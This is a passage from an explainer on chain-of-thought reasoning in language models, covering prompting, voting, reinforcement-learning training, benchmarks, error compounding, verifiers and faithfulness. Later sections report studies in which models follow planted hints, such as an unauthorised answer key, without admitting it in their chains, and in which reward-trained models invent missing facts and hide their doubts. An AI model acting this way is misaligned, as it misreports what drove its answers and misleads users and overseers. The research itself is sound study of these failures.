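4. After the last swap, it uses one more step to answer the question.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof for automata follows this pattern, and they extend it to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. Each token the transformer writes records what the machine changed at one step. To find the current contents of a memory location, the transformer looks up the last token that recorded a change to that location.

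A logarithmic number of steps doesn't add much because a circuit can check all the possible chains at the same time. With an alphabet of two symbols and an input of length 1,000, a chain of log₂ *n* steps is about 10 tokens long, so there are only 1,024 possible chains. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a looser limit for this case, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report the tighter one in the table.

Longer chains make more problems solvable. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that once the number of steps is at least *n*, raising it to any slightly higher power, such as *n*^1.01, always makes some new problems solvable. Their proof doesn't depend on unproved beliefs about circuits. Some familiar tasks also require a minimum number of steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that a simplified transformer, in which each lookup reads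 a single position, needs a number of steps at least proportional to *n* to multiply. Such a transformer can't multiply numbers of every length in a fixed number of steps.

### Why that power doesn't ensure correct steps

These theorems show what a network could do with some setting of its weights. They idealise the network in several ways, such as letting its arithmetic precision grow with the length of the text. More importantly, they don't show that training will find the right weights. Merrill and Sabharwal point this out themselves, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link to real trained models a central challenge for the field. Embedding models had the same problem on the LIMIT test, where suitable embeddings existed but the models didn't produce them.

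The theoretical limits apply to every setting of the weights that meets the assumptions, including whatever training finds, so they can be used to prove that a model will fail on some long enough inputs. The theory doesn't guarantee that a trained model will succeed on a task that transformers can do. In theory, a transformer with enough steps can multiply numbers of any length, but LaMDA gave 3 × 25 × 8 as 300 instead of 600.

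Some evidence suggests that trained models use the extra power. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as combining permutations, which is equivalent to tracking the cups. The gain was largest for networks with few layers, as the theory suggests. But these were artificial tasks with known methods. On ordinary questions in maths and science, *Reasoning about Reasoning* cites a finding that longer chains were associated with lower accuracy. A likely reason is that models write more on harder questions, so the finding doesn't show that the extra steps did harm.

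The number of steps can also be impractically large. If a method needs *n*² steps for an input of *n* tokens, the model would have to write 10 billion tokens for an input of 100,000 tokens.

### Prompting without examples

A few months after the first paper, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that chain-of-thought prompting could also work zero-shot, meaning without worked examples in the prompt. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and had the model write out its reasoning. They then added that reasoning to the prompt, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and had the model complete the sentence.

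Adding one sentence with no mathematical content to the prompt raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, the set of multi-step problems on which PaLM had made large gains, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but the sentence alone produced most of the gain. The model must already have been able to do the steps, and the sentence made it more likely to write them.

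The exact words made a large difference. These are some of the openings the researchers tried on MultiArith:

| Text before the model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt didn't help with common-sense questions. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that it would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, and chose "house". The steps were reasonable, but the expected answer was "child's room". In arithmetic, the model sometimes reached the right answer, then kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one.

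### Voting over several chains

Because an answer's probability is a sum over chains, sampling many chains and taking the most common answer may improve on a single run. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. PaLM solved 56.5% of GSM8K problems with the usual method of always taking the most likely token, and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 sampled chains.

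The most likely tokens don't always lead to the most likely answer. One problem describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40 when it took the most likely token at each step, but two sampled chains led to the right answer, 25, by different routes. If the mistaken chain had a probability of 0.4 and these two had 0.35 and 0.25, the mistaken chain would be the most likely of the three, but 25 would be the more likely answer, with a total probability of 0.6.

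Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain by the probability the model assigned to it. After they adjusted for length, accuracy barely changed (74.1%) because the model assigned very similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. Agreement between chains was a better sign of correctness, since answers that more chains agreed on were right more often. A system could therefore abstain when the vote is close.

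Voting, which means sampling several chains and taking the most common answer, may work because correct chains tend to agree while mistakes lead to many different answers. If so, the right answer can win even when most chains are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. With 40 chains, the right answer would get about 12 votes. If the other 28 votes are spread over 14 wrong answers, each gets about two.

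According to the same guide, accuracy keeps rising with more samples, but this isn't true if the wrong chains share a mistake. In another problem from Wei and colleagues' paper, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver ones, so 70 are gold. Suppose each chain has a 30% chance of answering 70 and a 40% chance of just subtracting 30 from 110 and answering 80, with the remaining answers scattered. In a vote of 40 chains, 70 beats 80 only about one time in five, and in a vote of 1,000 it almost never does. Adding votes makes the result more likely to be the model's most probable answer, which here is wrong.

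Chains can easily share mistakes because they all come from the same weights and context. If the question contains a trap, the model has learned a false fact, or a retrieved passage is out of date, most chains may go wrong in the same way, and their agreement will then look like confidence. Voting also can't help if no chain finds the answer. On a task that required joining the last letters of four words, a smaller model, UL2, scored 0% with and without voting.

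### From a prompt to a trained habit

Users of current reasoning models don't need to ask for steps, because developers have trained the models to write them. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used model of this kind, and other companies soon released similar models. The main training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and a program rewards the ones that succeed.

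In a typical version, the model writes several chains for a problem with a known solution, and a program checks only the final answers. Suppose two of eight chains reach the right answer. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average gives a score of 0.75 for each of those two chains and −0.25 for each of the other six. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in chains with positive scores more probable and those in chains with negative scores less probable, in proportion to the scores. Over many problems, this shifts probability towards the kinds of chain that tend to reach right answers.

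Models trained this way write much longer chains. They try an approach, review it, and sometimes switch to another. This catches many mistakes and is a large part of why current models are much better at mathematics than those of 2022. But when a model writes "let me check this", the check is also sampled text, so the model can still accept a wrong step.

The reward also has limits. If the program checks only the answer, the chain about the penguins gets the same reward as a sound one. If all eight chains are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method works best where a program can check whether an answer is right, as in mathematics and coding.

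### The argument from a chain to a correct answer

The argument for trusting an answer because it comes with a chain of thought has four premises, and Wei and colleagues' paper contains an example where each one fails, or at least is doubtful.

1. **The chain starts from true statements.** One question says that today is the palindrome day of 2020, when the date reads the same in both directions, and asks for tomorrow's date. LaMDA took today to be 29 February and correctly worked out that the next day was 1 March. But the palindrome day was 2 February.
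2. **Each step is valid.** The step 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 is not.
3. **The answer is what the steps imply.** LaMDA had to choose what waits alongside you in a reception area. It reasoned that only people do, which was option (d), and then answered (e), "hotels".
4. **The chain shows what produced the answer.** In the problem about the penguins, the model may have done the missing subtraction without writing it down, or it may have just repeated the last number. The text doesn't show which.

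If the first three premises hold, the answer is correct, because a sound proof establishes its conclusion however the model came up with it. The fourth premise matters when a reader uses the chain to judge an answer that the written steps don't fully prove. Suppose a model recommends one job applicant over another and lists that applicant's qualifications as its reasons. Every statement may be true and relevant, but if the model favored the applicant because of their name, a reader who checks the list will find nothing wrong.

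## Which tasks chain-of-thought improves

The school word problems that Wei and colleagues used suit chain-of-thought prompting unusually well, because each one breaks down into a few small calculations. Many questions people ask a language model don't break down this way. Sprague, Yin and colleagues measured how much the gain depends on the task in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024).

### Where the prompt helped

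They went through 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared answers with and without a chain of thought, with 1,218 comparisons in total. These were the average gains in score:

| Type of task | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Symbolic (sorting words, tracking objects) | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

Published results may overstate the benefit, since researchers tend to report what worked. But Sprague and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions themselves. The gain reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. The models gained little or nothing on tests of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

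The split also appears within MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The researchers sorted its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Questions with the sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought, and accuracy on the rest was almost the same with or without it. The sign roughly indicates calculation, but because it may appear only in the model's output, an operator can't always use it to decide beforehand whether to ask for reasoning steps.

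There were exceptions. Most of the models improved on StrategyQA, a test designed to reward breaking a question into parts, and some improved on a set of murder mysteries and similar puzzles. Because the pattern is an average, a particular task that involves no mathematics may still benefit.

To find out why calculation benefits most, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people, which overstates the actual number by 20%. The plan is to solve *n* × 1.2 = 48, and executing it gives 40. The researchers had models write each plan as a short program, then compared three ways of executing it: a model answered directly from the plan, a model worked through it step by step, or a Python interpreter ran it.

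Most of the improvement usually came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan. The interpreter did better still in most cases, but it doesn't check whether the plan is right. If the model's plan treats "overstated by 20%" as "subtract 20%", the interpreter will calculate 48 × 0.8 correctly and return the wrong answer, 38.4 people.

### Prompted steps and trained reasoning

These results measure the effect of chain-of-thought prompting on models from 2024 or earlier that would otherwise answer immediately. A current reasoning model writes a chain of thought whether or not the user asks for one, so adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt makes little difference, although the steps themselves are still valuable.

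*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the open model Qwen 2.5 with s1.1, a version of it with extra training in reasoning. The reasoning version was more accurate on mathematics and science questions. Its accuracy rose further when the researchers let it write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of cutting it off at 512.

Models have since advanced far beyond such tests in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240.

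OpenAI credits several kinds of training for Astra's abilities and reports its best score across effort levels, so these figures don't isolate the contribution of reasoning. Still, it seems unlikely that a model could produce results like these by answering immediately. Success in mathematics doesn't carry over evenly to other subjects. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers the humanities and sciences as well as mathematics, Astra scored 57.2% even with tools.

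### Tasks where steps do harm

People do worse on some tasks when they think aloud. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) took six such tasks from psychology and predicted that chain-of-thought prompting would hurt models on the three where models seem to share the human limitation that makes thinking aloud harmful.

Chain-of-thought made most models less accurate on one task, in which the model sees 15 made-up words that follow a hidden set of rules and decides whether a new word follows them too. The wrong words differ from a correct one by a single letter. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered at once and 64.4% when it wrote out steps. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Six of the seven other models tested both ways also did worse when they wrote out steps, though by smaller amounts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better. On a sample of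 440 problems, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o answering at once scored 94.0%, but this is weaker evidence because it compares two different models.

 

A second task was to pick out a face from five candidates that all fit the same description. Every model did worse after describing the faces in words. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 97.8% to 94.8%. A description such as "short brown hair" doesn't help tell the candidates apart if it fits all of them.

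The third task was to learn labels for ten vehicles by trial and error. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned step by step. Feedback on earlier guesses had already put the correct labels in its context. Liu, Geng and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning led the model to favour the easily stated rule over those labels.

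The researchers expected chain-of-thought to do no harm on the other three tasks, and mostly found none. GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions rose from 53.2% to 93.9% with chain-of-thought on one set of sentences. So if thinking makes people worse at a task, that is a reason to test a model on it without chain-of-thought, but chain-of-thought may not make the model worse.

### When a chain is too long

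Even on tasks where chain-of-thought helps, adding more steps can lower accuracy. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual curve as an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model splits a problem into *n* steps and must get them all right. Smaller steps are easier, but each still carries some risk, so let the chance of an error per step be 0.02 + 0.5/*n*². For a stronger model, the 0.5 becomes 0.1.

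| Steps | Weaker model correct | Stronger model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 91% |
| 5 | 82% | 89% |
| 10 | 78% | 81% |
| 20 | 65% | 66% |

The weaker model does best with five steps and the stronger one with two. This comparison leaves out real models' ability to go back and fix mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research that attributes the curve to errors accumulating in this way and finds that the best chain length shrinks as models improve. The paper itself proposes a different cause, a limit on how much the model's attention can handle.

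*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tests models on tasks designed to make longer reasoning lower accuracy. In the simplest task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. In its chains of thought, the model tries to use every number in the prompt.

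With five distractions in the question, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer. Harder questions can't explain the drop, because the researchers sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. But a chain may also be long because the model has already made a mistake. Results on logic puzzles suggest that this happens. Several models did better when asked for more reasoning, but when models chose how long to reason, longer chains were less accurate for most of them. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

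### Whether 2026 models still show it

Models from the first half of 2026 did. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, questioned models about small simulated worlds in which a program knows every fact. In the grid worlds, they ran two Claude models with extended thinking off and on. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Model | All questions | Reading what is visible | Predicting what an action causes |
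|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, thinking off | 5.9% | 3.7% | 20.1% |
| Opus 4.6, thinking on | 6.4% | 1.7% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | 7.2% | 2.8% | 19.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, thinking on | 7.7% | 1.1% | 24.0% |

Turning thinking on improved scene reading but worsened prediction. This is surprising because working out the effects of an action seems to call for step-by-step reasoning. The harder prediction levels contain notice-boards with false information, and a longer chain may give the model more chances to use it. Even with thinking off, the models could write brief steps in their answers, which could be up to 256 tokens long.

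In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant, but it led them away from a correct first answer on some trick questions and questions about everyday physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe. Long deliberation was associated with failure, and moderate reasoning worked best. Models often started from the answer options and looked for a justification. They did this less when they were made to reason first and match their answer to the options afterwards.

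*HalluWorld* and *BrainBench* came out before the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

### Steps bring in no outside facts

The first premise of the argument for chain-of-thought prompting is that the reasoning starts from true statements. Without a search tool, the model has to take those statements from the question or from its parametric memory.

Writing out intermediate steps can help a model use facts stored in its weights. A model that writes "Yoko Ono's husband was John Lennon" has Lennon's name in its context, which makes "Liverpool" more likely when it writes his birthplace. But if the weights don't hold a fact, the steps can only supply a guess. Steps don't always help a model combine facts, either. Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain from chain-of-thought on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions each require several linked facts.

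OpenAI's o3 is the best-known example of a stronger reasoning model that made more factual errors. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. o3 answered 59% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. o1 was also a reasoning model, so this comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the increase.

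### Questions without an answer

When a question lacks the facts needed to answer it, the correct response is to point that out. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight is not given. They made other questions by deleting information from ordinary problems. In the cafeteria problem, this would mean deleting the sentence about the 23 apples and keeping only the question of how many remain after the cafeteria uses 20 and buys 6.

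In one comparison, s1.1 and a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from on questions they should not have answered, even in mathematics and science. They often invented the information a question left out. With a larger reasoning budget, s1.1 became more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

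The chains often expressed doubt that the final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't report this in their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause. If a program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I can't tell" always earns 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. In another family of models, abstention got worse after the training stage that used this kind of reward.

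A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, so prompting can recover some of the loss. Newer models also do better in some settings. On *HalluWorld*'s grid-world questions about uncertainty, GPT-5.5 was wrong only 0.1% of the time, and thinking made no difference to the error rates of the two Claude models. But models still made mistakes about when to abstain in the benchmark's more realistic computer tasks.

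### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can have broad knowledge and still guess whenever it lacks the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test, designed for the testing company Artificial Analysis, that measures knowledge and guessing separately. The test has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

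If *c* answers are correct, *i* incorrect and *p* partly correct, and the model abstains on *a* questions, then

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, rather than among all questions. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, or about 37% of all questions, and its net score was 57 − 37 = 20.

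The same arithmetic gives the third figure from a net score and either of the other two. The table applies it to models from the April test and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions that had become too easy. Shares are approximate.

| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
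| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Models have improved a lot since late 2025, when only three of 36 gave more correct answers than wrong ones. But a low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful. On one version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model that knows little can reach that rate by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to.

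Claude Fable 5.1 answered more of the test's questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but leaving aside partial answers, about one in four of its answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's. Even among leading models, then, the one that answers more questions correctly can be worse at declining those it would get wrong. The test compares different models, not the same model with and without reasoning, so it can't show what reasoning contributes.

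## Whether the written steps are valid, and whether they produced the answer

A chain of thought can start from true statements and still end in a wrong answer. The argument for chains also assumes that every step is valid and that the final answer is the one the steps lead to. Anyone who uses the chain to judge the answer may also need it to be faithful, meaning that it shows what actually led the model to that answer.

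Validity and faithfulness are easy to confuse, but either can fail while the other holds. Suppose a teacher has four boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 8 pencils, and a model must work out how many are left. The correct answer is 40. In some runs, the prompt also includes a note with someone's guess.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid:** 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 8 = 40 | The model works out the answer by writing these steps. | The note gives 40. The model copies it and writes steps that fit. |
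| **Invalid:** 4 × 12 = 46, 46 − 8 = 38 | The model slips in the multiplication and answers 38 as a result. | The note gives 38. The model copies it and writes steps that fit. |

A reader can check the multiplication to tell a valid chain from an invalid one, and can compare the last step with the answer to catch a model that writes 48 − 8 = 40 and then answers 48. But the two chains in each row are identical, so a reader can't tell from them whether the model used the steps or copied the note.

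In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled 1,183 chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. They judged 23% of the chains with correct answers unfaithful, and 48% of those with wrong answers faithful. These figures are only suggestive, because the experts worked from the text, and some of the signs they looked for, such as skipped steps and contradictions, concern validity rather than faithfulness.

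### Right answers with flawed steps

In the 2022 hand check of LaMDA's chains, one or two of 50 correct answers were lucky. Later counts are often far higher. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 chains from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their correct answers, depending on the model.

Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 chains that reached a correct answer but contained an error:

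- In eight, the error was in a line of reasoning that the model was only exploring, or the model repaired it before concluding.
- In seven, the error was in a side remark.
- In seven, it was a numerical or algebraic mistake too small to affect the conclusion.
- In two, the argument for the answer itself failed.

In one of those two chains, the model answered a question about a mute on a violin's bridge. Part of the question was whether a certain quantity goes up or down. The model's argument was wrong, but the mute's added mass does lower that quantity.

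*GRACE* (2026) tests reasoning about a supplied text. Among chains with at least one step that the text did not support, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. Sometimes the model had used a fact from memory that happened to be right, and sometimes it corrected itself later in the chain. (*GRACE* calls the unsupported steps "unfaithful", but in the terms used here they are ungrounded.)

### How errors compound

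If each step is valid with probability *p* and errors are independent, all *n* steps are valid with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, the probability is 0.67 for 20 steps and 0.36 for 50. The AI researcher Yann LeCun relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the same formula also gives a reason for optimism. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s* is

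H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

At 98% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without an error. This rises to 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage, so a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and give only the result.

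Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion weights, which were nearly perfect at that turn when the history was error-free. For these models, one error made another more likely, so the simple estimate would be too optimistic.

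Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. But the reasoning models didn't refer back to those earlier turns, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model makes a mistake in the chain it is still writing.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single response and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5 corrected no mistakes along the way, its accuracy per step must have been about 99.99%. At 98% per step, its chance of completing 2,176 steps without a mistake would have been less than one in a billion billion. The familiar 98% is therefore much too low for simple steps by a strong model, though it could be too high for difficult ones. Even at 99.99%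 per step, GPT-5 got the total wrong in up to a fifth of attempts.

### Whether models repair their mistakes

Reasoning models often recheck their work, which can greatly raise the estimated probability that every step ends up right. Suppose a model makes an error in 2% of its steps but corrects four out of five of those errors. The error rate falls to 0.4% per step, and the probability that 50 steps all end up right rises from 0.36 to 0.82.

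Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that early models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried. Those results predate reasoning models, whose training rewards chains of thought that recover from a mistake and reach the right answer.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, have since tested recovery in 13 models of very different sizes by inserting errors into a chain and letting the model continue. Arithmetic errors cut the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%, but large models lost much less. Unit-conversion errors were harder to recover from, and still lowered the accuracy of mid-sized models by more than 5%. Superfluous steps did little harm to models of any size.

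Reasoning models can still fail to recover from disruptions to their chains. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that models accurately identified unhelpful thoughts when asked to, but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own chains. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), researchers interfered with the chains of nine reasoning models in seven ways, using 600 problems that all nine could solve. Both errors in content and changes in style could impair recovery.

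*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes many cases in which a reasoning model gave the correct answer after researchers had corrupted its chain of thought. This helps accuracy but makes the chain a worse guide to how the model reached its answer. If the chain contains 4 × 12 = 46 with no correction, and the model still gives the correct answer of 40, something other than the written steps produced it.

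Inserted errors may also be easier to repair than a model's own. A model that makes a multiplication error may well correct it on a second attempt, but one that has learned a false formula will probably use the same formula when it checks its work.

### Step-by-step verifiers

A developer can instead have a separate model check each step. Researchers call a model trained to do this a process reward model, because it can also reward good steps while another model is being trained. It scores each step based on the question and the preceding steps. An ordinary language model can do a similar job if its instructions are detailed enough. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), for example, instructs the model to find the earliest flawed step even when the final answer is correct.

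To train a verifier, developers need many labelled steps. People can mark each step as valid or invalid, but this is slow. A faster method has a model continue the chain from each step several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) notes that one such method uses only eight continuations per step, generated by a different model from the one that wrote the chain.

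Labels of this kind measure whether a chain can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is valid. If a chain contains 4 × 12 = 46 and six of the eight continuations correct it, the step scores 0.75. A valid step can score lower than that if it leads away from the answer. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, gave models facts such as "Fae is a cat", "Cats are carnivores" and "Every carnivore is not herbivorous", and asked whether it was true that Fae is not herbivorous. Once the model has established that Fae is a carnivore, "Fae is a mammal" follows from another of the supplied facts but doesn't help answer the question. GPT-3-generation models were good at producing valid single steps but often chose ones that didn't lead to the answer.

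An imperfect verifier can still improve results substantially. Suppose each step is valid with probability 0.98, and the verifier catches 90% of invalid steps and wrongly flags 1% of valid ones. If the system rejects any chain with a flagged step, about 24% of 50-step chains pass, and 90% of those are valid throughout, compared with 36% of all chains without the verifier. However, many of the rejected chains are valid.

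Real verifiers may do worse than this. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, applies an arithmetic check and a language-model judge to each solution. Together they find fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions that reach the correct answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* points out that giving the verifier the correct answer doesn't help it find such errors, because the solution's final answer is correct despite them.

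This calculation assumes independent errors, like the earlier one for checking an answer's claims. But a learned verifier is often trained on much the same data as the model it checks, and if both have learned the same false formula, the verifier will probably approve the step that uses it. Proof checkers avoid this problem for steps written in a formal language by applying fixed rules.

### What faithfulness requires

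A perfect verifier would show that the steps are valid, but not whether they produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets out three requirements for a faithful chain, using P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer.

- **Sufficiency:** the chain settles the answer. Given the chain, little uncertainty about the answer remains, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
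- **Completeness:** the chain includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Given the chain, the prompt tells an observer almost nothing more about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** the model uses the chain, so changing the chain changes the answer.

In the pencil problem, "48 − 8 = 40" is sufficient whether or not the model copied the note. Jia and colleagues stress that nobody can establish necessity by reading the chain. Testing for it requires changing the chain, for example by replacing 48 with 46, and seeing whether the answer changes.

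The main tests of faithfulness follow from these requirements. Planting a hint tests completeness. If the hint changes the answer but the chain doesn't mention it, the chain has left out something that mattered. Inserting mistakes into the chain or cutting it short tests necessity.

### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023, adding biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert or examples whose correct answers followed a pattern. These features influenced the models' answers but did not appear in the chains of thought.

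Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes both studies and repeats the second on a larger scale, with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. This came to 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them, the hint led the model to switch to that wrong answer. Young then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the chain of thought stated that the answer relied on the hint.

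| Hint | Answers changed | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

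Across all the hints, the rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

The exact figures are uncertain. A second method, which looked for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Some answers may also have changed by chance. If 3% of runs switched to the hinted answer for reasons unrelated to the hint, those runs would make up more than a quarter of the cases in the table's first row but only about 6% in the last row.

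People who see only the final response learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the chains and none of the responses.

### Truncated chains and early decisions

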